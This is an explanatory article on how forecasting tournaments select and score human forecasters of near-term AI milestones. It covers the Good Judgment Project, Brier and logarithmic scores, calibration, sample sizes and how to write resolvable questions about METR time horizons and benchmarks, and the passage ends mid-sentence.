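# Training and selecting human forecasters for near-term AI milestones

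## What forecasting tournaments are and why they are used for AI

AI forecasters assign probabilities to milestones, which are dated, checkable events or levels in what AI systems can do or how widely people use them. For example, they might forecast how long a software task the best AI system will be able to complete at the end of 2026. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, publishes a measure that could settle this question. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's task time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which the model is expected to succeed with a stated reliability. A model with a 50% task time horizon of five hours has a roughly even chance of completing a task that would take an expert five hours, although when it succeeds it usually works several times faster than the expert.

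A forecaster can answer with a quantile forecast, which gives several points of a probability distribution. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a blog post by a METR employee, reports a forecast made on January 14, 2026 for AI task time horizons that December. It had a 20th percentile of around 15 hours, a median of 24 and an 80th percentile of around 40, meaning a one-in-five chance of less than 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than 40. The best model METR had measured at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. The forecaster went higher because the recent pace might have been faster than the long-run one.

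A probability forecast answers a yes-or-no question with a single number. For example, the author gave a 20% chance that the 50% task time horizon would pass 40 hours by the end of 2026. Some milestones suit only this form, such as AI systems doing all AI research and development by the end of that year with no humans necessary, which the author put at 10%. The forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome, was just under a year for both. Both were therefore near-term forecasts, which have horizons of up to about two years.

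### Tournaments, polls and markets

In a forecasting tournament, organizers put the same questions to many people, wait for the outcomes, and score everyone by the same rule. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, the psychologists Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argued for this method on the grounds that ordinary predictions are too vague to be proven wrong. "Might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or of 90%, and a pundit whose prediction misses can reply that the event nearly happened or will happen eventually. A numerical probability with a deadline leaves much less room for either reply.

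Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, also complain that the two sides in arguments over AI seldom commit to forecasts precise enough to turn out wrong. Leaders of AI companies predict systems that match or surpass humans within a few years, while skeptics expect a modest gain in productivity.

Organizers can collect forecasts in two main ways, both defined in *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024). In a prediction poll, each forecaster states a probability, an algorithm combines the probabilities, and each forecaster receives an accuracy score once the outcome is known. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of $0.30 then corresponds to a probability of about 30%. A trader who believes the true probability is 50% has a reason to buy,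 and buying pushes the price up.

In a poll, the organizer decides how much each opinion counts, for instance by giving more weight to people with good records, whereas traders in a market decide this by how much they stake. Pavel Atanasov, who worked on both formats, wrote in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that traders often misjudge when to bet large and when to bet small, which may add noise to the price. Markets also need enough people willing to trade, and some address this with an automated market maker, a program that always offers a price.

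In a randomized experiment with more than 2,400 people and 261 events, *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* found that prediction market prices were more accurate than a plain average of poll answers. Polls of people working in teams were more accurate than the market, however, once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, and then recalibrated the result. That market had no automated market maker. When Atanasov and colleagues later compared team polls with a market that had one, the two were statistically tied. The choice of forecasters made a much bigger difference than the choice between polls and markets. In both formats, small crowds of proven forecasters were more accurate than crowds about three times their size. All of this evidence comes from geopolitical questions, but it suggests that someone setting up an AI forecasting project should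 focus more on whom to ask than on which format to use.

### The ACE tournament and the Good Judgment Project

The first large study of this kind, which Philip Tetlock reported in a 2005 book, covered about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts on world affairs. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. But Tetlock and colleagues later pointed out that he had promised the experts anonymity and offered no public contest to win, so the study showed how experts typically perform and gave little evidence of how well anyone could do with an incentive to be accurate.

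The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, took up that second question in a program called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), which ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* gives the goal as making intelligence forecasts much more accurate, precise and timely through better ways to elicit, weight and combine many people's judgments. Five university-based groups competed. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), each built its own platform and ran its own tournament on the same questions, with forecast horizons from a few weeks to several months. A typical question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012. The official measure was the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so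 lower is better.

The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, won the tournament. According to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), the project began its first year with 2,246 volunteers from professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and similar sources. They were not representative of the public, since everyone needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests, and 83% were men. Those who answered enough questions received $150 at the end of the year, regardless of accuracy. The project randomly assigned people to work alone, in teams or in a market, with or without a short training course, so that it could compare the methods while competing.

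After the first year, the project put the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, in five teams of twelve. These were the first superforecasters. Outside experts consulted by the project disagreed about the idea. Some expected the superforecasters to fall back toward the average, since luck must have put many of them at the top, but as a group they did not. In the second year, for forecasts made in the first week a question was open, when least is known, superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.25, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is worst, while ordinary teams averaged about 0.39. People picked their own questions, so this raw comparison partly reflects who chose the easy ones, but superforecasters also led by a wide margin when Mellers and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each question.

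Tetlock and colleagues report that the Good Judgment Project's best combined forecasts beat the simple average of a control group by 60% and the rival teams by 40%. They credit roughly 10% each to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, to training, and to teams and markets, and a further 35% to the statistical methods that combined the forecasts. The results therefore reflect the whole system rather than the accuracy of a single superforecaster working alone. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA stopped funding the other university groups after the second year, and the Good Judgment Project continued until 2015.

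IARPA (2017) later released the project's data, which contains millions of forecasts. Much of what researchers know about forecasting skill comes from this data. According to IARPA, its ForeST program also ran SciCast, a tournament with hundreds of questions about science and technology.

"Superforecaster" now has a fairly exact meaning in research. Murphy and colleagues apply it to anyone who finished in the top 2% in a year of the ACE tournament, or who later qualified through high accuracy on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Most qualified through ACE. The label reflects working conditions as well as talent, because the original superforecasters spent their later tournament years in teams with one another. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* concludes that they were "partly discovered and partly created".

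### Who collects forecasts about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts answer its monthly surveys alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, hosts individual questions. In one, 109 forecasters predicted what the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of AI benchmarks, would be on August 31, 2026. AI Digest runs a yearly survey, which AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes as covering benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes the 2025 answers. RAND, a policy research organization, gathered forecasts on geopolitics, technology and policy from several thousand people through its Forecasting Initiative, but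 has ended the program and keeps only a read-only archive.

### Knowing AI, forecasting well, and forecasting AI well

Predicting what AI systems will do next year is a different ability from building them or forecasting geopolitical events. Someone who builds AI systems or has won a geopolitical forecasting tournament may or may not have it.

For the question about METR's measure, knowledge of AI includes knowing which tasks METR uses, how it turns results into hours, and which companies are close to releasing a new model. Domain experts are people chosen for this kind of knowledge rather than for their forecasting record. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel include highly cited machine learning scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists.

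In geopolitics, such credentials are a poor guide to accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues summarize earlier research as finding surprisingly little relation between accuracy and education, professional experience or eminence. Atanasov also reported in Scientific American that poll forecasters who considered themselves experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than those who rated themselves modestly. AI might be different, because an employee who has used an unreleased model has information that outsiders can't read about, whereas most of what a forecaster needs to know about an Italian government is in the newspapers.

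General forecasting skill resembles a set of habits: checking how often similar things have happened, giving probabilities that match real frequencies, and revising them often in small steps. Superforecasters have shown this skill mostly on geopolitical questions between a month and a year ahead. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Kokotajlo (2019) thinks these habits look like general truth-finding skills, because people who were accurate on some of the project's fairly varied tournament questions tended to be accurate on others. But he concedes that the tournament offers no direct evidence about how predictable advanced AI is.

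People can demonstrate skill at forecasting AI only on AI questions with known answers. RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* introduces Lennart Heim as a researcher on the computing resources behind advanced AI who also reached the top tier of forecasters on RAND's public platform. This combination of expertise and forecasting success is very promising, but the platform's questions covered geopolitics and policy as well as technology, so his rank alone doesn't measure how well he forecasts AI.

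### Why a track record on AI is hard to build

The obvious way to find good AI forecasters is to give many people many AI questions and keep those who score well. The Good Judgment Project could do this with world politics because its questions resolved quickly. They stayed open for 102 days on average, and the project had scored 199 of them after two years.

Forecasting research on AI has progressed much more slowly. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast long-term risks to humanity. By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 near-term questions on climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI, according to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall. It is not yet known whether forecasters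 who are accurate over a few years are also accurate over five to eight. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* points to questions about 2030 as a way to find out.

Ten questions with related outcomes also provide less evidence of a forecaster's skill than ten unrelated ones. If models improve faster than expected, for example, a forecaster who guessed low will probably miss on several benchmarks at once, and perhaps on company revenues too.

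New AI results can make forecasts out of date within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey, opened on April 20, 2026, in which respondents forecast the longest task time horizon, at 80% reliability, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

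The January forecast of the 50% task time horizon was outdated just as quickly. Within weeks, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. Planned Obsolescence called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. By then the measurements were also becoming less reliable, because METR had few very long tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Roughly three quarters of the probability in the January forecast was above 16 hours, so a forecaster could have been right about the technology without a reliable measurement to confirm it.

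Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that forecasters across the field lack settled questions against which to check their calibration. They also find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that top models score so high that the test no longer separates them. In late 2025, four companies released major models within 25 days, each briefly taking the lead. A forecasting record that takes three years to build therefore covers systems and tests that have since gone out of use.

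One remedy Sarma and colleagues suggest is supporting tournaments on intermediate milestones towards artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Forecasters can learn from questions about next December's benchmark scores or next year's revenues because the answers arrive soon, but these questions cover only a small part of what most people want to know about AI.

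## How forecasts are scored, and how skill is told from luck

The January forecast gave a 20% chance that the 50% task time horizon would pass 40 hours by the end of 2026. The Brier score for such a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the time horizon passes 40 hours by then, and 0.2² = 0.04 if it does not. A forecaster's Brier score is the average of these squares over all questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

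*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of AI forecasting systems, uses this 0-to-1 version. The ACE tournament used a version that adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer. A forecaster who gives 20% to "yes" also gives 80% to "no", so if the answer is "yes" the score is 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. On yes-no questions this is always double the 0-to-1 score, so the scale runs from 0 to 2. The superforecasters' second-year average of 0.25 was on this scale, which corresponds to about 0.125 on the ForecastBench scale. Without the conversion, the superforecasters would look no better than someone who always says 50%, since that scores 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale.

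### Why honesty pays

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe. The Brier score is proper, and the proof in Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's *Foresight Arena* (2026) takes one line. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but states f. On the 0-to-1 scale, the score they should expect is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

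The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when f equals q. Someone who believes the probability is 20% expects to score 0.16 if they report 20%, and 0.1825 if they report 5%, perhaps to sound decisive.

Many natural-looking rules fail this test. If the score were the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring, a forecaster who believed 20% would expect a score of 0.32 for reporting 20% and a lower, better score of 0.20 for reporting 0%. Forecasters would do best by rounding to 0% or 100%, and the organizers would not learn their actual probabilities.

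### Logarithmic scores and scores for numbers

The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so 0 is perfect and everything else is negative. It differs from the Brier score mostly at the extremes. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. The higher forecast scores about 0.009 better if the event happens and 2.3 worse if it does not. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, where lower is better, the higher forecast is only slightly worse if the event does not happen, at 0.998 instead of 0.980. Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores because it wants good forecasts of rare events with large consequences, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% can matter a great deal.

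Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. The mathematics department at the University of York set no such limit when it switched its football forecasting contest to logarithmic scores. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) reports that some players finished on minus infinity after giving 100% to outcomes near the end of the contest that didn't happen.

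With three or more possible answers, the Brier score can also favor a forecaster who gave the correct answer less probability. In MacKay's example, Brazil wins a match. One forecaster gave 55% to a win and 45% to a draw, and another gave 50%, 30% and 20% to a win, draw and loss. The second gets the better Brier score because the first put so much on a single wrong answer. The logarithmic score ignores how forecasters divide probability among the outcomes that did not happen. The difference could matter for a question such as which company will have the top-scoring model in December.

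Quantile forecasts need a different rule. The usual one is the pinball loss, which charges a different price for missing high and missing low. For the 80th percentile, each hour by which the outcome exceeds the forecast costs 0.8, and each hour by which it falls short costs 0.2. Raising the stated figure by an hour therefore saves 0.8 if the outcome lies above it and costs 0.2 if the outcome lies below. These balance exactly when the forecaster sees a 20% chance of the outcome being above, which is what an 80th percentile means. In general, for a percentile written as a fraction τ, with stated value x and outcome y:

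- if y is at or above x, the loss is τ(y − x);
- if y is below x, the loss is (1 − τ)(x − y).

The January forecast's 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles were about 15, 24 and 40 hours. If the outcome were 20 hours, the three pinball losses would be 1, 2 and 4, averaging 2.3. If it were 60 hours, they would be 9, 18 and 16, averaging 14.3. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to a whole distribution by taking twice the average pinball loss over all percentiles. It also equals the 0-to-1 Brier score for "will the outcome be at most x?", added up over every value of x.

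Both scores are in the units of the question, which is awkward for quantities that double every few months, because one question with an outcome in the hundreds of hours can outweigh ten others. Organizers can instead score the logarithms of the numbers, so that missing by one doubling brings the same penalty at 10 hours as at 100.

### Calibration and discrimination

A single average hides why a forecaster did badly. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, review a standard way of splitting the Brier score into three parts:

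Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination.

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. If a share b of the events happen, it equals b(1 − b) on the 0-to-1 scale, which is the score of someone who states b every time. To measure the other two parts, an analyst groups all the forecasts of about 10%, all those of about 20%, and so on. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and b, so it is large when events given high probabilities happen much more often than events given low ones.

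Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions, giving a probability of 20% for half and 80% for the other half. The predicted events happen in 30% of the first group and 70% of the second. The table compares this forecaster with someone who sorts the questions equally well but states more accurate probabilities, and with someone who always says 50%. Scores are on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Forecasts | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
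|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or 80% | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The third forecaster is perfectly calibrated but not useful, because the forecasts don't discriminate between events that happen and events that don't. The first is overconfident but still useful, and an organizer can correct most of the overconfidence afterwards by pulling the forecasts toward 50%. An organizer can't correct a lack of discrimination in a similar way, because doing so requires knowing something about the individual questions.

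Splitting a score into calibration and discrimination works best when every question concerns the same kind of event, such as rain tomorrow. In a mixed tournament, the share of questions that resolve "yes" depends partly on wording. "Will the top score exceed 80%?" and "Will the top score stay at or below 80%?" are the same question with opposite answers. Merkle and Hartman point out that these arbitrary labels change the measured calibration and discrimination, and they propose averaging the results over the possible labelings. The estimates are also biased in small samples, so they are only a rough guide for a forecaster with 30 resolved AI questions.

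*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Vieira, 2026) divides the score differently, into three parts that can't be negative. One of them, calibration-in-the-large, is the squared gap between a forecaster's average probability and the share of events that happened. It is a simple check for AI forecasts. If someone gave a set of milestones an average probability of 30% and half of them arrived on time, that person probably expected slower progress than occurred.

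### Comparing people who answered different questions

A Brier score depends partly on how uncertain the questions are, so it means little unless the reader knows what they were. MacKay compares a place where it rains on half of all days with one where it rains on one day in ten. A forecaster who knows only these frequencies scores 0.25 in the first and 0.09 in the second, on the 0-to-1 scale. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from different tournaments. The same problem arises within a tournament if people choose their own questions, since anyone can improve their average by answering only questions with nearly certain outcomes.

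One remedy is to standardize scores within each question by subtracting the average score of everyone who answered from each forecaster's score, then dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. A result of −1 then means one standard deviation better than the average, whether the question was easy or hard. However, dividing by the standard deviation means the score is no longer strictly proper, because the standard deviation depends on the outcome. It is therefore safer to use standardized scores for analysis afterwards than to announce them as the rule that decides who gets paid.

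A difficulty adjustment estimates how hard each question was from everyone's scores and subtracts that estimate from each forecaster's score. This can change the ranking only when forecasters answer different sets of questions. It works better if the analyst estimates question difficulty and forecaster skill together, because otherwise a hard question that attracted only strong forecasters will look easy.

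Metaculus's peer score compares forecasters who answered the same question. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and each other forecaster's. If three people give 80%, 60% and 40% to an event that happens, their peer scores are about +49, +6 and −55. The scores on a question always sum to zero, so a high peer score can reflect weak competitors as well as a strong forecaster. A head-to-head score makes the same comparison between two competitors, which may be individuals or combined teams.

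Forecasters can also skip questions. Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by the sum of their peer scores and gives a 0 for any question skipped. In its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasting bots, one bot's average score would have put it in the top five, but it answered only 51 of 297 questions and finished 41st. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) suggests giving people the community's median forecast wherever they have not made their own. ForecastBench replaces a missing forecast with the crowd's forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, and with 50% on questions generated from datasets.

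In March 2026, ForecastBench changed its headline figure to the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%,

with the Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale. Always saying 50% gives 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. A Brier score of 0.103 becomes 67.9%. This does not mean that the forecaster got 67.9% of questions right. It is the score of someone who gives 67.9% to everything that happens and 32.1% to everything that does not.

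Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper, but withdrew the claim on March 5 after readers objected. On a single question, taking the square root undoes the squaring and leaves the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, which rewards rounding to 0% or 100%. The incentive to exaggerate shrinks quickly as questions are added, and in their example it is very small with ten independent questions. ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so the new index does not change its rankings.

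### Early and late forecasts

Most tournaments let people revise their forecasts until the question closes. The ACE tournament required each team to forecast every day. It averaged the daily scores within each question and then across questions, so a question open for months counted the same as one open for a week. Individual volunteers in the Good Judgment Project could join a question whenever they liked, and researchers have mostly averaged their scores from the day of their first forecast.

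Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, argue that this rewards waiting, since questions usually get easier as news arrives. For example, on a question that is open for ten days and ends in "yes", Ana says 60% for the first five days and 90% for the last five. Ben says nothing until day six, then also says 90%. Ben never had a better forecast than Ana, but his score is far better because it leaves out the first five days, when the question was harder.

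Some researchers fill the gap with the average score of the people who did forecast that day, but Ben then benefits from their work. Schuler and colleagues instead score each missing day as if the forecaster had spread the probability evenly over the answers, which on a yes-no question means 50%. They also give later days more weight. In the linear version, which they recommend, day 1 has a weight of 1, day 2 a weight of 2 and so on:

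time-weighted score = sum of (day number × that day's Brier score) ÷ sum of day numbers.

The table gives the results on the 0-to-2 scale, assuming that the group averaged 0.40 on the days Ben missed.

| Scoring method | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average from first forecast | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Missing days get the group's average score | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Missing days count as 50% | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Missing days count as 50%, later days weigh more | 0.10 | 0.15 |

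Filling in the missing days puts Ana ahead. The weights narrow her lead because they count the early days less. Schuler and colleagues defend the weights by arguing that a late error, made when good information is available, is stronger evidence of poor foresight than an early one. They accept that an early forecast may be more useful to someone who has to act on it, but argue that a person who is right early and wrong later was probably lucky at first.

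Their evidence supports filling in missing days more strongly than it supports weighting by time. In a simulation where they set each forecaster's true skill, the scores that took timing into account tracked that skill better than the plain Brier score. But the simulation assumed that skilled people delay less, and the advantage disappeared when Schuler and colleagues removed this link. In data on 9,694 Good Judgment Project forecasters, the linear time-weighted score gave nearly the same results as the unweighted score with 50% for missing days. The plain Brier score gave clearly different results, including small benefits from training and ordinary teams that the time-weighted score does not show.

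Schuler and colleagues prefer the linear weights partly because they give superforecasters the biggest lead. This is weak support, since that lead partly reflects how the project selected superforecasters and put them in teams.

Questions that can close early also create a scoring problem, because forecasters can improve their expected score by giving a higher probability than they believe. Most questions of the form "will an AI system reach this score by December?" are of this kind, since they can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the end. Suppose such a question has two halves, and a forecaster believes there is a 50% chance that the event happens at the end of the first half and no chance after that. If it happens, the first-half forecast determines the whole score. If it does not, the forecaster switches to 0% for the second half, and the first-half error counts for only half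 of the average. The best first-half forecast is then 67%, although the forecaster believes 50%. If the weights rise linearly over time, the best forecast is about 80% on a question that lasts many days, because the first half carries only about a quarter of the total weight.

The remedy is to fix each day's weight in advance. Metaculus does this by averaging scores over the whole period a question was scheduled to stay open, even if the answer comes early. It also uses spot scores, which count only the forecast standing at one set moment. Asking everyone for a forecast in the same week, as a survey does, avoids most of these difficulties.

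### How many questions it takes

The best way to compare two forecasters is to score them on the same questions and take the difference between their scores on each one. A surprising outcome then worsens both scores, so its effect partly cancels out. MacKay shows that chance still gives this difference a standard deviation of at most d per question on the 0-to-1 Brier scale, where d is the typical gap between the two people's probabilities. For people who typically disagree by 10 percentage points, that is at most 0.10.

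Now suppose one of them really is better, by 0.02 on average. This would be the case if one forecaster were always 5 points from the true probability and the other 15 points away in the same direction, since 0.15² − 0.05² = 0.02. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, an organizer needs

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.10 ÷ 0.02)² = 14² = 196 questions.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the true difference to 0.01 quadruples the number of questions needed to about 780. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov get about 350 questions for a difference of 0.02, using a less demanding one-sided test but assuming that the forecasts differ by 15 points.

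Few AI forecasters have records this long. The Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of superforecasters and domain experts had only 38 scored questions. With the same spread of 0.10, that sample would reliably reveal only differences of about 0.045 or more, so the two groups could differ meaningfully in skill even though they scored about equally well. Metaculus' spring 2026 comparison of bot and professional forecaster teams had 99 questions. The bots' average head-to-head score was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. That implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question, so detecting a true gap of 1.25 with 80% power would take more than 1,600 questions. Metaculus rightly warns against reading the result as a tie.

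Picking the best forecaster from a large field is harder still. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. In a one-on-one contest, someone with errors of 10 points beat someone with errors of 15 points 78% of the time. But the tournament winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The best contestants gave nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same score. Among the many who were slightly off, a few got better scores because they happened to err in the direction of what occurred.

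Aldous assumed that contestants make independent errors, but notes that real people working from the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction. When he made the whole field less accurate, better forecasters did win more often, though less reliably than one might expect. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) used the real forecasts of 57 contestants and simulated the match results. The actual winner would have needed about 576 matches for a 95% chance of winning, even if their probabilities had been exactly right. The third-placed contestant would have needed about 1,024.

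Finishing first is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, and good results on a fresh set of questions are stronger evidence. The original superforecasters continued to do well on new questions in the years after the project selected them. Someone who screens hundreds of candidates should also expect a few to look excellent by chance. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the market prices they were given, and found none that clearly had after correcting for the number of tests.

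Prizes for the top few also weaken the incentive to forecast honestly, because a proper scoring rule encourages honesty only in people who care about their average score. Someone in third place with a few questions left has a better chance of winning if they exaggerate their forecasts. MacKay, who was leading one of the York contests, instead protected his lead by giving cautious forecasts close to the bookmakers' odds, which his nearest rival turned out to be using. He won by 0.002, but he reckoned that the winner of that 64-match contest needed a margin of about 0.02 to be fairly sure of being the best forecaster.

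### Why AI questions arrive in clumps

The figure of 196 holds only if each question is a separate test of skill, but the release of one much stronger model can settle many AI questions at once, including which company is in the lead. Different companies also often make fast progress in the same years, because they use similar methods and draw on the same growth in computing power.

When comparing two forecasters, it matters whether the differences between their scores are correlated across questions. If both underestimated progress by the same amount, a surprise release worsens their scores equally and doesn't help show which is better. But if one was consistently more optimistic about AI, the release favors that forecaster on every question it affects. The optimist may then win ten questions because of one good judgment about the pace of progress, or one lucky guess.

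If questions come in blocks of m, and the score differences within a block have a correlation of r, a standard formula multiplies the required number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)r. For blocks of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the 196 questions become about 370. The 0.1 is only an illustration. At a correlation of 0.5, the requirement is about 1,080 questions. At 1, it is 1,960, because each block of ten then contains only as much evidence as a single question.

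An analyst who ignores the blocks will be too confident. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing AI models, makes the same point about treating repeated samples as independent. With a factor of 1.9, the usual standard error is about 27% too small. Analysts commonly correct for this by redrawing whole blocks at random when they estimate the uncertainty, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with groups of paraphrased questions. For AI forecasts, a block could be all the questions that depend on one release or come from one year. Metaculus addresses the problem in its rankings by giving closely related questions less weight.

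Calibration is just as easy to misjudge. If a forecaster gives 20% to each of ten milestones and one unexpected model achieves them all, events given 20% will have happened 100% of the time. One year of results isn't enough to tell whether the forecaster was badly wrong or correctly saw a 20% chance of such a model.

Adding more benchmark questions about the same December does little to help tell skill from luck. Questions spread over several years, or about matters that a single model release is unlikely to decide, each provide more evidence but take longer to collect. That delay is one reason for the interest in intersubjective scores, which compare forecasters with one another before anyone knows the outcome.

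## Turning an AI milestone into a question that can be scored

Organizers can score a forecast only if people can later agree on what happened. A question must therefore specify a quantity, a date, a source that settles the answer, and rules for unusual cases. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026) does this for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. The quantity is a company's rank on the test. The source is one column of a web page run by the Center for AI Safety, as of about 5 p.m. Eastern Time on December 18. The hour can matter when the lead changes often.

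Carefully written questions still fail quite often. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. The paper's own system uses AI agents to write questions and other agents to reject ambiguous or unresolvable ones, and it kept 1,499 of 14,073 drafts. An expert forecaster checked 100 of the kept questions by hand, and three had to be annulled. In two cases the permitted sources did not publish the required data, and in the third a US government shutdown had stopped its collection. Question writers can prevent some of these failures by checking that the source has published the same figure before and by naming a second source.

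Loosely worded milestones are harder to score. In January 2026, the METR employee who writes Planned Obsolescence also forecast ten AI achievements described in everyday language, and scored them that August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). One, solving the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, was easy to settle because several AI systems had done it. Another was writing a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal could publish. AI agents had by then proved or refuted more than a dozen open conjectures, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper. The author called the result ambiguous, though "beaten in spirit". A third was organizing a child's birthday party, and the two AI models that helped with the scoring disagreed about whether an AI had probably done this without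 anyone documenting it.

### Three versions of "AI can do a software engineer's job"

Nobody could score a forecast that "AI will be able to do a software engineer's job" as it stands, because the claim could turn out to be true only for junior engineers, or only at a price no employer would pay.

A simple way to make it scorable is to replace the job with a fixed list of tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from public Python projects, and automatic tests check each solution. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe the survey that AI Digest ran from November 2024 to January 2025, which included this question:

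*What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st 2025?*

The organizers counted only scores from a single attempt at each problem, because engineers usually can't try several solutions against hidden tests and keep one that passes. This rule excluded a widely quoted score of 71.7% for OpenAI's o3 model, which they understood to be a best-of-five result.

The question doesn't cover other programming languages, large projects, deciding what to build, or code quality beyond passing the tests. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass.

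A second version uses METR's task time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute put a question of this kind to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which can be paraphrased as:

*In what year will an AI model first succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more?*

Eight hours is about a working day, so this is closer to the original claim. But an employee who fails at one day's work in five, perhaps without noticing, may need a lot of supervision. Test tasks also tend to be tidier than real ones. Epoch AI points out that the seven machine learning problems in METR's RE-Bench give clear feedback and seldom require working on several jobs at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

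The third version gives up on measurement and asks people to judge. Adapting a definition that LEAP uses for artificial general intelligence (AGI), it might read:

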